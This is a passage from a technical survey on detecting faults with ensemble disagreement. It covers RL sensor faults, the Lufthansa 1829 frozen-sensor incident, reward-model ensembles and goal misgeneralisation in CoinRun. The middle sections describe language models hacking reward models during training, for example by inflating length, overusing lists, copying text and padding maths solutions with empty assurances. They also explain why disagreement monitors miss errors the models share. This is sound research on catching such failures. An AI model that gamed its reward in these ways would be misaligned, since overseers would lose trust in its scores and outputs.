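Suppose the robot has stopped 1 metre from the wall, and its readings in training ranged from 0.2 to 10 metres.

| Fault | Successive readings (metres) | Likely effect on the critics |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.4, 1.9, −0.6, 2.3 | They disagree on readings outside the training range |
| Slow drift | 1.01, 1.02, 1.03, 1.04 | They agree until the readings leave the training range |
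| Stuck at a plausible value | 4, 4, 4, 4 | They agree |
| Dead channel | 0, 0, 0, 0 | They disagree, because zero is unfamiliar |

With random noise, the size of the errors matters most. Errors of a few centimetres would never take the reading out of its normal range. The critics also cannot detect jumps between readings unless their input includes earlier readings. Their estimates will jump too, so an engineer who plots the average estimate across critics over time may notice a fault that the disagreement at each step does not reveal.

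A dead channel that reads zero is easy to detect only if zero is an unusual reading. Mittag and colleagues used a simulated lunar lander with two leg-contact sensors, each of which reads 1 when its leg touches the ground and 0 otherwise. If a contact sensor dies in flight, its reading stays correct until touchdown. Zero is also the ideal tilt reading, so a dead tilt sensor would show the lander as upright.

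Drift is harder to detect, and it can do as much damage. Danesh and Fern (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, simulated noise, drift and dead sensors in seven control tasks, along with a calibration fault that multiplies readings by a constant. They corrupted at most a fifth of the readings so that the agent would not crash immediately. On the lunar lander, the average reward fell from 213.5 to 185.8 with noise, 129.3 with drift and 124.4 with dead sensors.

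Danesh and Fern's detectors predict future readings and compare them with the actual ones, but drift can be hard to detect this way. If the robot's range sensor drifts by 1 centimetre per step, the reading is 3 metres too high after 300 steps, but a prediction made from the latest reading differs from the next one by only 1 centimetre. A prediction 20 steps ahead is off by 20 centimetres. Danesh and Fern found that drift was much harder to detect than the other sensor faults when their networks predicted one step ahead, and that predicting 10 or 20 steps ahead helped. But the longer predictions delayed the alarm by at least as many steps and made dead sensors harder to detect. The paper's results on drift are not fully consistent. In three of the seven tasks, it reports a perfect average AUROC over all four sensor faults for the same one-step predictor, which is possible only if the predictor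 detected drift perfectly in those tasks.

A sensor stuck at a plausible value is the worst case for the critics. Driving at full speed with 4 metres of clear floor ahead is an ordinary situation, so each input looks normal on its own. The fault is visible only across several steps, when the robot keeps moving but the measured distance does not shrink. A model that predicts the next state can detect this. If the robot moves 10 centimetres per step, the model predicts 3.9 metres and the sensor reads 4.0. One such error may be too small to trigger an alarm, but the errors all have the same sign, so a running total like CUSUM could add them up. While the robot stands still, no method that relies on this sensor alone can distinguish a stuck reading from a correct one.

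Mittag and colleagues did not test stuck sensors, but two of their faults also consist entirely of real readings. One delays the readings, and disagreement between next-state models detected this delay at close to chance. The other shuffles some channels in time, so a tilt from one moment appears beside a speed from another. On the shuffled channels, disagreement had an AUROC of 0.668, presumably because some of the combinations were unfamiliar, while PEDM, the ensemble that compares its predictions with the actual next state, scored 0.932.

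### Noise that persists

Dirt on a camera lens distorts every image in a similar way, whereas most earlier benchmarks drew a new random error at each step. Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, therefore tested noise that becomes correlated over time. Their noise n at step t is

nₜ = φnₜ₋₁ + εₜ

where ε is a new random error. With φ = 0, the errors are independent. With φ = 0.95, the value that the paper uses for illustration, most of each error carries over to the next step.

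Nasvytis and colleagues trained the agents with independent noise. At a random moment in each test, the noise became correlated but stayed the same size, so a detector could not succeed merely by detecting the presence of noise. The tests used three types of scenario. In the simplest, the true state never changes and the readings consist only of noise, and PEDM's average AUROC was 0.51. It was 0.59 when the noise distorted what the agent observed, as a faulty sensor would, and 0.57 when the noise altered the state itself and therefore the dynamics.

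In the simplest scenario, the AUROC is 0.5, as expected. While the errors are independent, one reading carries no information about the next, so a well-trained model always predicts the long-run average. After the switch, it still predicts the average, and the readings lie just as far from it as before, so the prediction errors have the same distribution.

PEDM's score is this prediction error, not the spread of value estimates, so the experiment did not test critics directly. But critics that receive one reading at a time should do no better. Each reading is as common after the switch as before, so the distribution of the critics' disagreement stays the same, at least until the agent's responses lead it into new states.

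Results from Reacher, a simulated robot arm, also support this explanation. PEDM scored between 0.81 and 0.87 when the noise in the arm's observations was correlated with the noise one step earlier, but 0.50 or 0.51 when it was correlated with the noise two steps earlier. In the second case, errors in neighbouring readings are still independent, so a model that relates only neighbouring readings cannot detect the correlation.

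Nasvytis and colleagues' own detector, DEXTER, examines the last ten readings of each channel. It calculates hundreds of statistics, such as the number of peaks and the correlation between successive readings, and passes them to an isolation forest, a set of random decision trees that treats a data point as anomalous if a few splits are enough to separate it from the rest. DEXTER then averages the scores of all the channels. It beat every other detector in 30 of the 32 settings with correlated noise, and its average AUROCs were 0.86, 0.83 and 0.70 in the three types of scenario.

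DEXTER was much weaker on severe faults in the agent's actions or the physics, such as a strong external force. PEDM won nine of these ten cases, with an average of 0.93 against 0.65. On minor versions of the same faults, DEXTER won nine of ten, with an average of 0.74 against 0.65. None of these twenty cases involved a faulty sensor, but they suggest that PEDM's one-step prediction works well when a fault causes a large, immediate error, while DEXTER's use of a history of readings is more useful when the effect is small and persistent. Nasvytis and colleagues suggest combining the two methods.

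### Later results

Detecting persistent noise does not require hundreds of statistics. *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) keeps DEXTER's design but uses only two statistics per channel, the mean of the last ten readings and a measure of how close the earlier readings are to the latest one. In 24 of the correlated-noise settings, DEEDEE beat DEXTER in 16, tied in one and lost in seven, with an average AUROC of 0.82 against DEXTER's 0.75. It trained in about two seconds, compared with 20 minutes for DEXTER. The paper reports that DEEDEE outperformed PEDM in all 24, but in its table PEDM is ahead in one, by 0.87 to 0.82.

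The mean reveals persistent errors because averaging shrinks them much less than independent ones. If each error has a standard deviation of 1, the mean of ten independent errors has a standard deviation of 0.32. For persistent errors with φ = 0.95, it is 0.92. Individual readings have the same spread in both cases, but the ten-step mean varies almost three times as much when errors persist.

In the six-task comparison by Mittag and colleagues, DEXTER no longer had an advantage. On the four faults common to every task, its average AUROC of 0.905 was slightly below PEDM's, though above that of ensemble disagreement. DEXTER took 46 steps on average to raise an alarm, compared with 27 for disagreement and 12.5 for PEDM. The pattern for minor faults also reversed, with PEDM scoring 0.827 and DEXTER 0.780 at the mildest severity. Three of the four faults corrupted readings, but none was persistent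 noise of an unchanged size, so the result does not contradict the earlier one.

DEXTER detected delayed readings barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.508 on the lander. A delayed sequence is a normal sequence that arrives late, so its statistics are normal too. To detect the delay, a detector has to compare the readings with other information, such as the commands the agent has just sent to its engines. PEDM does this, and in the first lander tests by Mittag and colleagues it was the best detector of delayed readings, with an AUROC of 0.697.

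### Many networks or many sensors

When five critics read the same range sensor, only the models are redundant. Disagreement among them is probably caused by an unfamiliar reading, but the reading may be false even when they agree.

Redundancy of sensors requires a separate input for each critic or group of critics. Suppose three critics use the range sensor and three others use only a camera. With the range sensor stuck at 4 metres, the range critics estimate 7.9, 8.0 and 8.1, while the camera critics estimate 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1. The variance of all six splits into two parts:

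Total variance = average variance within the groups + variance between the group averages

Here the total variance is 9.007, of which 0.007 is within the groups and 9 is between them. The small variance within the groups means each sensor's readings resemble those its critics were trained on. The large variance between the groups means the sensors imply different values, which neither group could show alone. An engineer should therefore record the two parts separately. The groups must also share no layers, because if a shared network first merges the camera image with the range reading, the false distance can affect all six estimates.

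Critics that use different sensors can disagree even when no sensor is faulty. For example, a camera can detect a puddle that a range sensor cannot. A critic that uses only the range reading can at best estimate the average value over all situations with that reading, with and without puddles, so even perfect critics would disagree about a wet floor. Critics that use two identical range sensors agree closely when both sensors work, which allows a low threshold, but dust may blind both sensors at once. A camera and a range sensor are less likely to fail together, but their critics disagree more often when nothing is wrong, so they need a higher threshold.

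Few recent experiments seem to compare value estimates from separate sensors. DEXTER and DEEDEE come closest, since they fit a separate model to each channel, but those models produce anomaly scores rather than values, and the detectors average the scores instead of comparing them. Averaging makes a fault in a single channel harder to detect. With the lander's eight channels, a rise of 0.4 in one channel's score raises the average by only 0.05. Neither detector can identify a contradiction between two channels if each looks normal by itself. Nasvytis and colleagues list features that span several channels as future work.

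A disagreement between two sensors does not show which one is wrong. A third sensor allows a majority vote, but the vote gives the wrong result if two sensors fail in the same way.

### Frozen sensors on an Airbus

This happened on 5 November 2014 to an Airbus A321 carrying 109 people from Bilbao to Munich as Lufthansa flight 1829 (Aviation Safety Network, *Serious incident Airbus A321-231 D-AIDP, Wednesday 5 November 2014*). The interim report by Germany's air accident investigators, BFU (2015), describes what went wrong. The flight-control computers compared the sensors using a fixed threshold, and no learned model was involved.

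The aircraft had three sensors for the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the angle becomes too large, the wing stalls, so a protection system lowers the nose when the measured angle reaches a limit. About eight minutes after take-off, in air at −35°C, two of the sensors froze. Their recorded values stayed at 4.2° and 4.6°, both plausible for a climbing aircraft, and nothing happened for several minutes.

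However, the protection limit falls as the aircraft approaches the speed of sound. By 08:03 it had dropped to 4.2°, while the computers, relying on the frozen sensors, still calculated an angle of 4.5°. When the co-pilot disengaged the autopilot, the protection system pushed the nose down. The aircraft was soon descending at 4,000 feet per minute, even though the co-pilot was pulling back on the sidestick. The captain took over, pulled the sidestick fully back and stopped the descent about 4,000 feet below the aircraft's original height.

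The third sensor still worked, but it had no influence on the protection system because the computers calculated the angle from units 1 and 2 alone while both were available. They used unit 3 only in a check that rejected any unit whose value differed from the mean of all three by more than a threshold. About a minute after the autopilot went off, the computers rejected unit 3, the only one with a working sensor. This did not cause the descent, since unit 3 was already excluded from the calculation.

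Comparing each sensor with the mean was bound to single out the third one. If two sensors read a and the third reads c, the mean is (2a + c)/3. The third sensor differs from the mean by two thirds of the gap between a and c, and the other two each differ by one third. So the sensor in the minority always reaches the threshold first, whether or not its reading is correct.

The captain had to pull on the sidestick for almost an hour to hold the aircraft level. The crew first switched off unit 3, which changed nothing. Technicians on the ground, who had received the values from all three units, then suggested that sensors 1 and 2 might have frozen. When the crew switched off unit 2, the computers changed to a mode without the protection system, and the aircraft flew normally again. In December 2014, Airbus published an emergency procedure for such cases that told pilots to switch off two of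 the three units. According to BFU, an examination of the sensors found no contamination, damage or defect that would explain why they stuck.

Investigators of a 2008 accident near Perpignan found that two angle-of-attack sensors had failed from a common cause. Flight Safety Foundation reports that water entered both sensors when workers rinsed the aircraft three days earlier, then froze during the flight. A shared cause like this can make a majority vote far less reliable than it would be if the sensors failed independently. Suppose each of three sensors has a 1 in 10,000 chance of freezing on a given flight. If they freeze independently, at least two will freeze on about 3 flights in 100 million. If one freezing incident in ten also affects a second sensor, at least two will freeze on about 3 flights in 100,000, a thousand times as often.

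## Reward-model ensembles and reward hacking

The Airbus computers rejected the only working sensor because it disagreed with two frozen ones. An ensemble of reward models can fail in a similar way, because developers usually build all its members from one pretrained language model and train them on the same human comparisons, so they can make the same mistakes. Reward models also have a problem that sensors do not, because developers use them to select or train a language model's answers, and this process favours high scores whether or not the answers deserve them.

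### How optimisation moves answers away from the data

A reward model learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, each with a label for the one people preferred. The usual training method assumes that

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

where r is the reward model's score. A lead of one point corresponds to a 73% chance of being preferred. This is the *Bradley-Terry model*. The pairs contain ordinary answers, so the scores of unusual ones are extrapolations. In a survey of reward models for reasoning tasks, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) report that accuracy can fall when the subject, difficulty or format changes.

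Best-of-K selection, which keeps the highest-scoring of K candidates, makes unusual answers more common. Researchers measure this change with the *KL divergence*, which is the average, over the selected answers, of the logarithm of how many times more likely selection made each one. For best-of-K, it is at most ln K − (K − 1)/K, or 1.8 for 16 candidates and 8.4 for 12,500.

Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. It maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence, where β sets the penalty for moving away from the original model. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, start from the known solution to this problem:

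new probability of an answer ∝ original probability × e^(reward/β)

Suppose the original model gives a good answer and a bad one equally often. The reward model correctly gives the good answer a reward of 1, but gives the bad one 1.5 when it should give 0. The trained model then gives the bad answer 62% of the time with β = 1, and 99.3% of the time with β = 0.1. Monteiro Paes and colleagues say that the damage from a reward error grows exponentially with the error and with 1/β. Strictly, the relative weight on the overrated answer grows exponentially, since the damage cannot exceed the difference between the best and worst answers.

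In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to summarise Reddit posts. As the language model moved away from its starting point, a reward model's accuracy on the new summaries fell towards chance (50%).

An ensemble of reward models might show where reward hacking happens, because its members tend to disagree on inputs unlike their training data. If training produces an answer that one reward model overrates by accident, the others will probably score it lower.

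Combining reward models may improve training, and their disagreement may reveal reward hacking, but these are separate claims. Averaging their scores cancels individual errors whether or not anyone monitors how much the models disagree, so better answers after training do not show that disagreement would have revealed hacking.

### Three rules for combining scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to turn several scores into one reward:

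- **Mean:** the average score.
- **Worst case:** the lowest score.
- **Mean minus variance:** the average score minus λ times the variance, where λ sets the penalty for disagreement.

Suppose five reward models score three answers, and λ is 0.5:

| Answer | Scores | Mean | Worst case | Mean minus variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 9, 9, 9, 10 | **8** | 3 | 4.8 |
| B | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5 | **5** | 5 |
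| C | 4, 6, 6, 7, 7 | 6 | 4 | **5.4** |

Each rule chooses a different answer. The mean ranks A highest despite its one low score, which may reflect a fault in the answer or in the reward model that gave it. The worst-case rule protects against overrating as long as at least one member scores the answer correctly or too low, but it can reject a good answer because one member scores it too low.

The third rule chooses A when λ is below about 0.38, as the mean does, and B when λ is above about 0.83, as the worst case does. Its choice also depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling every score doubles the means but quadruples the variances, which has the same effect as doubling λ, so the rule would switch from C to B. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by subtracting the standard deviation, which doubles along with the scores. Subtracting one standard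 deviation would select A, which would score 5.5.

Bradley-Terry training creates a further problem for the worst-case rule. The arbitrary zero point of a reward model's scores can differ from prompt to prompt, so a correction calculated over a whole calibration set does not make the members' scores comparable. If one member scores every answer to a prompt ten points below the others, the worst-case rule always uses that member's score. Eisenstein and colleagues add a small training penalty that pushes the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

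### An early test of disagreement as an error signal

In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) tested whether disagreement between models could reduce the need for human labelling, as Seung and colleagues had proposed thirty years earlier. They copied one pretrained language model, gave each copy a new random final layer, and trained the copies on bootstrapped samples of human comparisons between summaries.

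The main experiment allowed labels for 4,096 of about 93,000 comparisons. To choose each one, the program drew 16 at random and took the one on which the ensemble's members disagreed most. The resulting reward models were not significantly more accurate than ones trained on randomly chosen comparisons. Two other selection methods did no better.

That result alone does not show that disagreement is a poor guide to error because, for example, all the comparisons might have been about equally informative. Gleave and Irving therefore trained a reward model on the full set of human comparisons and treated its predictions as the truth. They trained ensembles on labels sampled from this model and compared the members' disagreement with the error in their combined prediction.

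The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 for an ensemble of three and peaked at 0.36 with 42 members. By the paper's calculation, disagreement explained no more than 13% of the variation in error. The test also could not count mistakes shared by the ensemble and the oracle.

The ensemble's average was much more informative than its spread. When the average gave one summary a 70% chance of being preferred, people preferred it about 70% of the time. An ensemble can therefore make sound predictions even when its members' disagreement is little help in identifying which ones are wrong.

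Gleave and Irving suspected that the ensemble members were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model. They suggested training several language models from scratch, but also extrapolated from their results that thousands of members might be enough. This seems optimistic, because adding members from the same pretrained model does not expose the error they all share.

### Conservative rules with a simulated judge

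Coste and colleagues tested whether ensembles could prevent *overoptimisation*, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality falls. Measuring true quality with people would require a great many ratings, so they used a seven-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters. This "gold" model labelled pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts, and they trained smaller reward models on the labels. Each ensemble contained five of these smaller models, which differed only in the random initial weights of their final layer and the order of their training data. They also ran a version of the experiment with 25% of the labels flipped at random to imitate disagreement among human raters.

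They first tried best-of-K selection with up to 12,500 candidates, using reward models of 44 million parameters. Without label noise, each of the three rules raised the final gold score about 30% above the average for a single reward model. With noise, the improvement was as much as 70% to 75%. The mean eventually overoptimised on the noisy labels, while the two conservative rules did not.

Overoptimisation was harder to control in reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, the conservative rules reduced it but did not eliminate it. Adding a small penalty, with a weight of 0.01, stopped it with almost no loss of performance. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2 to stop it, which lowered the final gold score.

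These results are good evidence that combining reward models improves training, but the design excluded an important source of shared error. The gold model both supplied the labels and scored the outcome, so the labels could not be systematically biased relative to the standard of success. With human labels, if tired raters favour summaries that copy the original text, every reward model trained on their choices may learn to favour them too.

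### Different pretraining and shared flaws

Eisenstein and colleagues tested Gleave and Irving's explanation directly, using human comparisons. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which determined the starting weights and the sample of text. They then fine-tuned each one into five reward models with different seeds, giving 25 reward models for each size and task.

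The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. For the largest size, three billion parameters, accuracy on Reddit summaries was 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet two models with different pretraining chose different summaries from the same 16 candidates more than half the time.

Ensembles of five reward models with different pretraining seeds also gave better results than ensembles with different fine-tuning seeds. Eisenstein and colleagues used best-of-K to select summaries, then had a larger reward model compare them with summaries from the original language model. With the largest reward models, summaries selected using the mean rule won 90% of comparisons when the ensemble had different pretraining seeds and 87.3% when it had different fine-tuning seeds. Summaries selected by single reward models won 85.3% on average. The conservative rules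 made little difference, although they had made a large one with noisy labels in the study by Coste and colleagues. The mean rule was usually the best or close to it.

Reinforcement learning still produced reward hacking. Quality, as scored by the larger reward model, fell during training most often with single reward models and least often with ensembles whose members differed in pretraining. Evaluation with a separate language model, which had not been trained on the human comparisons, revealed more hacking than evaluation with the larger reward model. The larger reward model was trained on the same data as the ensembles, so it probably shared some of their errors.

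Eisenstein and colleagues identified five hacks that survived even in ensembles with different pretraining:

| Task | What changed during training |
|---|---|
| Helpful dialogue | The share of answers written as lists rose to about 50%, against 8% in the human comparison data |
| Reddit summaries | Length doubled |
| Reddit summaries | The longest passage shared with the original post doubled |
| Factual news summaries | Summaries became much shorter |
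| Factual news summaries | Summaries contained fewer numbers |

Language models trained on the individual members of an ensemble generally developed the same habits. The human data showed a slight preference for longer summaries and for copying, which training then exaggerated. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training moves the answers into regions where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong way.

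When reward models share an error, combining their scores can fail to prevent reward hacking, though their disagreement might still reveal it. Suppose three reward models learn from summaries of up to 200 words, in which longer ones tend to be better, and add 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 points per 100 words. A bloated summary of 1,000 words then gets 9, 10 and 11, while a good one of 200 words gets 1.8, 2.0 and 2.2. The bloated summary scores higher whether the scores are combined by taking the mean, the worst case or the mean minus half the variance. But its variance is 0.67, compared with 0.027 for the good summary, so an alarm based on disagreement could go off. If all three models had added exactly one point per 100 words, there would have been no disagreement to detect.

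### Does disagreement detect hacking?

Few of these experiments test disagreement as a detector. Gleave and Irving compared disagreement with error on existing summaries, not on summaries a language model produced while being trained for a high score. Coste and colleagues tracked disagreement during reinforcement learning. Under the mean rule, the variance among the five reward models almost tripled with clean labels and grew about 2.5-fold with noisy ones. The variance also started much higher with noisy labels, so a threshold chosen for one case would not have suited the other.

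Penalising the variance between the reward models' scores limited its growth to about 20% with λ = 0.1 and noisy labels. The penalty is meant to do this, but it also makes disagreement a less useful warning of reward hacking. It favours answers that all the reward models score highly, including those they all overrate. Any hacking that remains is therefore more likely to be the kind that disagreement cannot reveal.

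Every 2,000 training steps, Eisenstein and colleagues measured how similarly pairs of reward models ranked five answers to the same prompt. The rank correlation fell during training, especially with a weak KL penalty, and was lower for pairs with different pretraining. This is consistent with the idea that disagreement shows when scores stop being trustworthy.

A rise in average disagreement during training is weak evidence that disagreement can detect reward hacking. The number of training steps also rises, so it would correlate with hacking just as well. A useful detector must distinguish a training run that is hacking the reward from one that is improving, or hacked answers from sound ones at the same stage of training.

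*Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) comes closer to the right test by comparing uncertainty with the gap between a reward model's score and that of a larger gold model. The ensemble's disagreement did not rise steadily with this gap, but the paper's own uncertainty estimate, taken from the final layer of a single reward model, generally did. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the ensemble, because its members were smaller to keep the total number of parameters similar.

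*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026), a study of hacking in reasoning models, uses the same three reward models to compute both the reward and the uncertainty. An error common to all three would raise the reward without raising the uncertainty, so the uncertainty measure could miss it.

The ensemble studies report correlations and averages, which do not show how many hacks a disagreement alarm would catch or how often it would flag honest answers. A fuller test would apply the disagreement score to labelled examples of hacked and honest answers and report an AUROC. Suitable data now exist. *RH-Detect* (2026), for instance, uses a common benchmark to compare six language models as detectors of reward hacking.

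### Longer training and larger ensembles

Rentschler and Roberts (2026) show in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* what can happen when training continues for long enough. They trained a language model on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, without giving it the correct answers. After each solution, they asked an evaluator, "Is the answer correct?" The reward was the logarithm of the probability that the evaluator gave to "Yes". In the first experiment, the model was its own evaluator.

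Accuracy at first rose from about 30% to over 90%, nearly matching the result of training with the correct answers. But when Rentschler and Roberts continued training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions came to be full of empty assurances that the answer was the only logical conclusion, or repeated the final answer many times.

They then averaged the log-probabilities of four evaluators: the model itself and three frozen models from other developers. This made the reward smoother, but accuracy eventually collapsed in the same way. Most of the evaluators accepted the same formulaic reasoning.

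Averaging logarithms is a fairly cautious rule. If three evaluators give "Yes" a probability of 99% and the fourth gives it 1%, the average is −1.16, which is a lower reward than the −0.69 an answer gets when all four give it 50%. One very low probability could thus outweigh three high ones, yet training still led to reward hacking. The experiment is a clear counterexample to the idea that combining separately built evaluators is enough to prevent hacking. It does not test whether disagreement could serve as an alarm, because Rentschler and Roberts report the combined reward and not the spread between evaluators.

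Giving the evaluator a few correct answers helped more than adding evaluators. Accuracy stayed stable when the evaluator's prompt included the correct answer for 10% of the problems, and declined only slightly at 1%. A formula that generally gets high scores from the evaluator is less likely to work when the prompt includes the correct answer.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues explain theoretically why larger ensembles have limits. They treat each reward model as an independent draw from a training procedure whose average score for an answer is r̄. As the number of reward models J grows, a language model trained on their mean reward performs more like one trained on r̄. The upper bound on the difference in performance shrinks in proportion to 1/√J, so going from five reward models to 500 reduces it tenfold.

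A large enough ensemble gives the same result as training on the true reward if r̄ equals that reward, but if r̄ is biased towards long answers, a larger ensemble reproduces that bias more precisely.

The theorem also helps explain why different pretraining seeds were useful. Adding members that differ only in fine-tuning moves the ensemble's mean towards the average reward for one pretrained model, which still reflects that model's peculiarities. Varying the pretraining as well averages out those peculiarities, but doesn't remove a bias in the human comparisons.

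The theorem is little help in deciding how many members are enough, because its guarantee includes a constant that can be as large as e^(2M/β)/β, where M is the largest possible size of a reward. With M = 1 and β = 0.1, that is almost five billion. The theorem also covers only the mean rule, and Monteiro Paes and colleagues did not run experiments on ensembles.

Conservative rules are not a dependable solution. In Afrin and Shihab's maths test, neither the worst-case rule nor the disagreement penalty chose reliably better answers than the mean, and both overestimated their chosen answers slightly more than the mean did.

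### Alternatives to an ensemble

Ensembles are still the most common way to estimate a reward model's uncertainty, according to *RewardUQ* (2026), but they require a lot of computation. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes several versions that require less, including separate heads on a shared trunk and LoRA ensembles, in which each member has its own small set of additional weights. An earlier comparison cited in the paper found LoRA ensembles more effective against reward hacking than separate heads, although the members of both share most of their network.

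Other methods look for unusual answers using the internal representations of a single reward model. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) compares these representations for answers from before and after reinforcement learning. It uses the share of new answers that would be extreme outliers among the old ones, for example with a probability below 1%, as a warning sign. This share rose as hacking emerged. But it measures how much the answers have changed, so a real improvement in style might raise it too.

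*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) trains one model to exploit the reward model and another, the auditor, to recognise the exploits from the reward model's internal activity. The auditor then reduces the reward for suspicious answers during ordinary training. Unlike disagreement, this can in principle catch a flaw that every member of an ensemble shares, if the first model finds it.

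Ono and colleagues instead ask how easily a small change to the reward model would reverse its assessment of an answer. Their method, SignCert-PO, uses a common form of reinforcement learning in which the language model writes several answers to each prompt. Training makes an answer more likely if its score is above the group's average and less likely if it is below. The answer's score minus the average is its *advantage*, and the sign of the advantage determines the direction of the update.

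The final layer of a reward model multiplies a list of features by a list of weights. The smallest change in those weights that would flip the sign of an answer's advantage is

Δ = |advantage| / distance between the answer's features and the group's average features

SignCert-PO multiplies the advantage by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε is the size of change it guards against. If ε is 0.1, an answer with an advantage of 0.6 and a feature distance of 2 has Δ = 0.6/2 = 0.3, so its update keeps two thirds of its strength. An answer with an advantage of 0.2 and a distance of 4 has Δ = 0.2/4 = 0.05. Its multiplier is −1, so training makes the answer less likely instead of more likely.

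This resembles building an ensemble from every final layer within a distance ε of the current one and checking whether any of them would disagree about the sign. It needs no extra reward models and adds almost no training time. Ono and colleagues also tested Δ as a predictor of error, and found that the reward model agreed with a gold model more often on answers with a large Δ.

They compared the trained language models by how often a gold model preferred their answers to human-written ones. The ensemble used the mean-minus-variance rule with three reward models. AdvPO is the method from the 2024 paper that estimates uncertainty from a single reward model's final layer, and BSPO changes how the reward model is trained:

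| Win rate (%) | Summaries, Pythia 1B | Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 15.7 | 27.3 | 25.2 | 35.6 | 37.8 | 47.9 |
| One reward model, no safeguard | 21.0 | 66.9 | 63.6 | 89.9 | 26.9 | 42.3 |
| Ensemble of three | 6.1 | 59.6 | 38.1 | 81.8 | 38.3 | 46.9 |
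| BSPO | 40.4 | 78.3 | 50.0 | 63.1 | 31.3 | 43.8 |
| AdvPO | 47.0 | 58.1 | 69.1 | 90.0 | 36.0 | 48.6 |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0 | 66.0 | 72.0 | 91.2 | 48.6 | 50.8 |

SignCert-PO had the highest win rate in five of the six settings. The ensemble did worse than a single reward model on all four summarisation tests and better on both instruction-following tests. Its members were smaller than the single reward model, to keep the total size comparable. Coste and colleagues had instead compared a single reward model with an ensemble of five models, each the same size as the single one. However, Ono and colleagues found that larger members did not help for the smallest summariser. Several of the figures for the ensemble, BSPO and AdvPO come from a single training run, so small differences mean little.

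The benefit of combining reward models is therefore less certain than the early results suggested, at least for a fixed total size. SignCert-PO can identify verdicts that a small change would reverse, but it may miss an answer that the reward model overrates too strongly for a small change to matter. When Ono and colleagues lowered the weight of the KL penalty from 0.01 to 0.001, the gold model's scores collapsed both with and without SignCert-PO.

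## Misbehaviour: when the models have learned the same wrong goal

An agent can misbehave even when its reward is correct, unlike in reward hacking, where the evaluator gives bad behaviour a high score. If two goals earned the same reward throughout training, the agent may have learned the wrong one, and it will pursue that goal competently in situations where the two differ. An ensemble offers little protection if all its members learned the same wrong goal.

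*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent keeps its skills in new surroundings but uses them for a goal its designers did not intend. A disagreement alarm is more likely to catch a capability failure, in which the agent gets stuck or acts senselessly, because such an agent soon reaches unfamiliar states.

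An agent with the wrong goal may look entirely normal. In a small grid maze, Langosco and colleagues calculated the probability that an agent was pursuing some goal, given its path. It was 0.9999 both for an agent that found the goal in its new position and for one that went to the old position, but 0.07 for an agent that could only repeat a memorised route.

### CoinRun

In CoinRun, a simple video game, the agent starts at the left of each level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns its only reward, 10 points, for reaching a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall, so "go right" and "get the coin" earned the same reward. When they moved the coin to random places, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. Training runs with different random seeds gave the same result, so disagreement may not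 reveal the wrong goal in ensembles whose members differ mainly in their seeds.

They also tested the agent's critic on 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a coin in view. Its value estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference.

Suppose five critics have all learned to value the right-hand wall in this way, with γ = 0.99. The wall is 60 steps from the start, and someone has moved the coin to step 20. The critics' estimates are then about 10 × 0.99ᵈ, where d is the distance to the wall:

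| Agent's position | Critics' estimates | Value if the agent went to the coin | Value if it keeps going right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5.5 | 8.2 | 0 |
| Beside the coin | 6.7 | 10 | 0 |
| 20 steps past the coin | 8.2 | 8.2 | 0 |
| At the wall | 10 | 6.7 | 0 |

The values in the third column are based on the assumption that the agent can walk back. All five estimates rise together as the agent leaves the coin behind, even though the agent will earn nothing. The same estimates are correct on the original levels, so calibrating the critics on more of those levels would not reveal the problem.

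The critics might still disagree about the moved coin because it is a distribution shift, but that depends on what their networks represent. In training, views from the middle of a level contained no coin. A network that does not represent coins will therefore process a view with a coin in the middle much like a familiar view without one. Langosco and colleagues did not measure disagreement across an ensemble, so how much a moved coin would raise it is unknown.

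Another weakness of monitoring the critics is that the agent may be pursuing a different goal from the one they value. Langosco and colleagues replaced the end wall with one the agent could pass through. The critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but the agent went through it in all 114 cases. Its policy had apparently learned "go right" while its critic had learned "be at the wall". Even if critics learned to value the coin, the agent might still not go to it.

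### How much contrary evidence training needs

A few training levels that separate the two goals may be enough to correct the agent. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels greatly reduced misgeneralisation. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) spread the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level, and the agent then handled coins placed anywhere.

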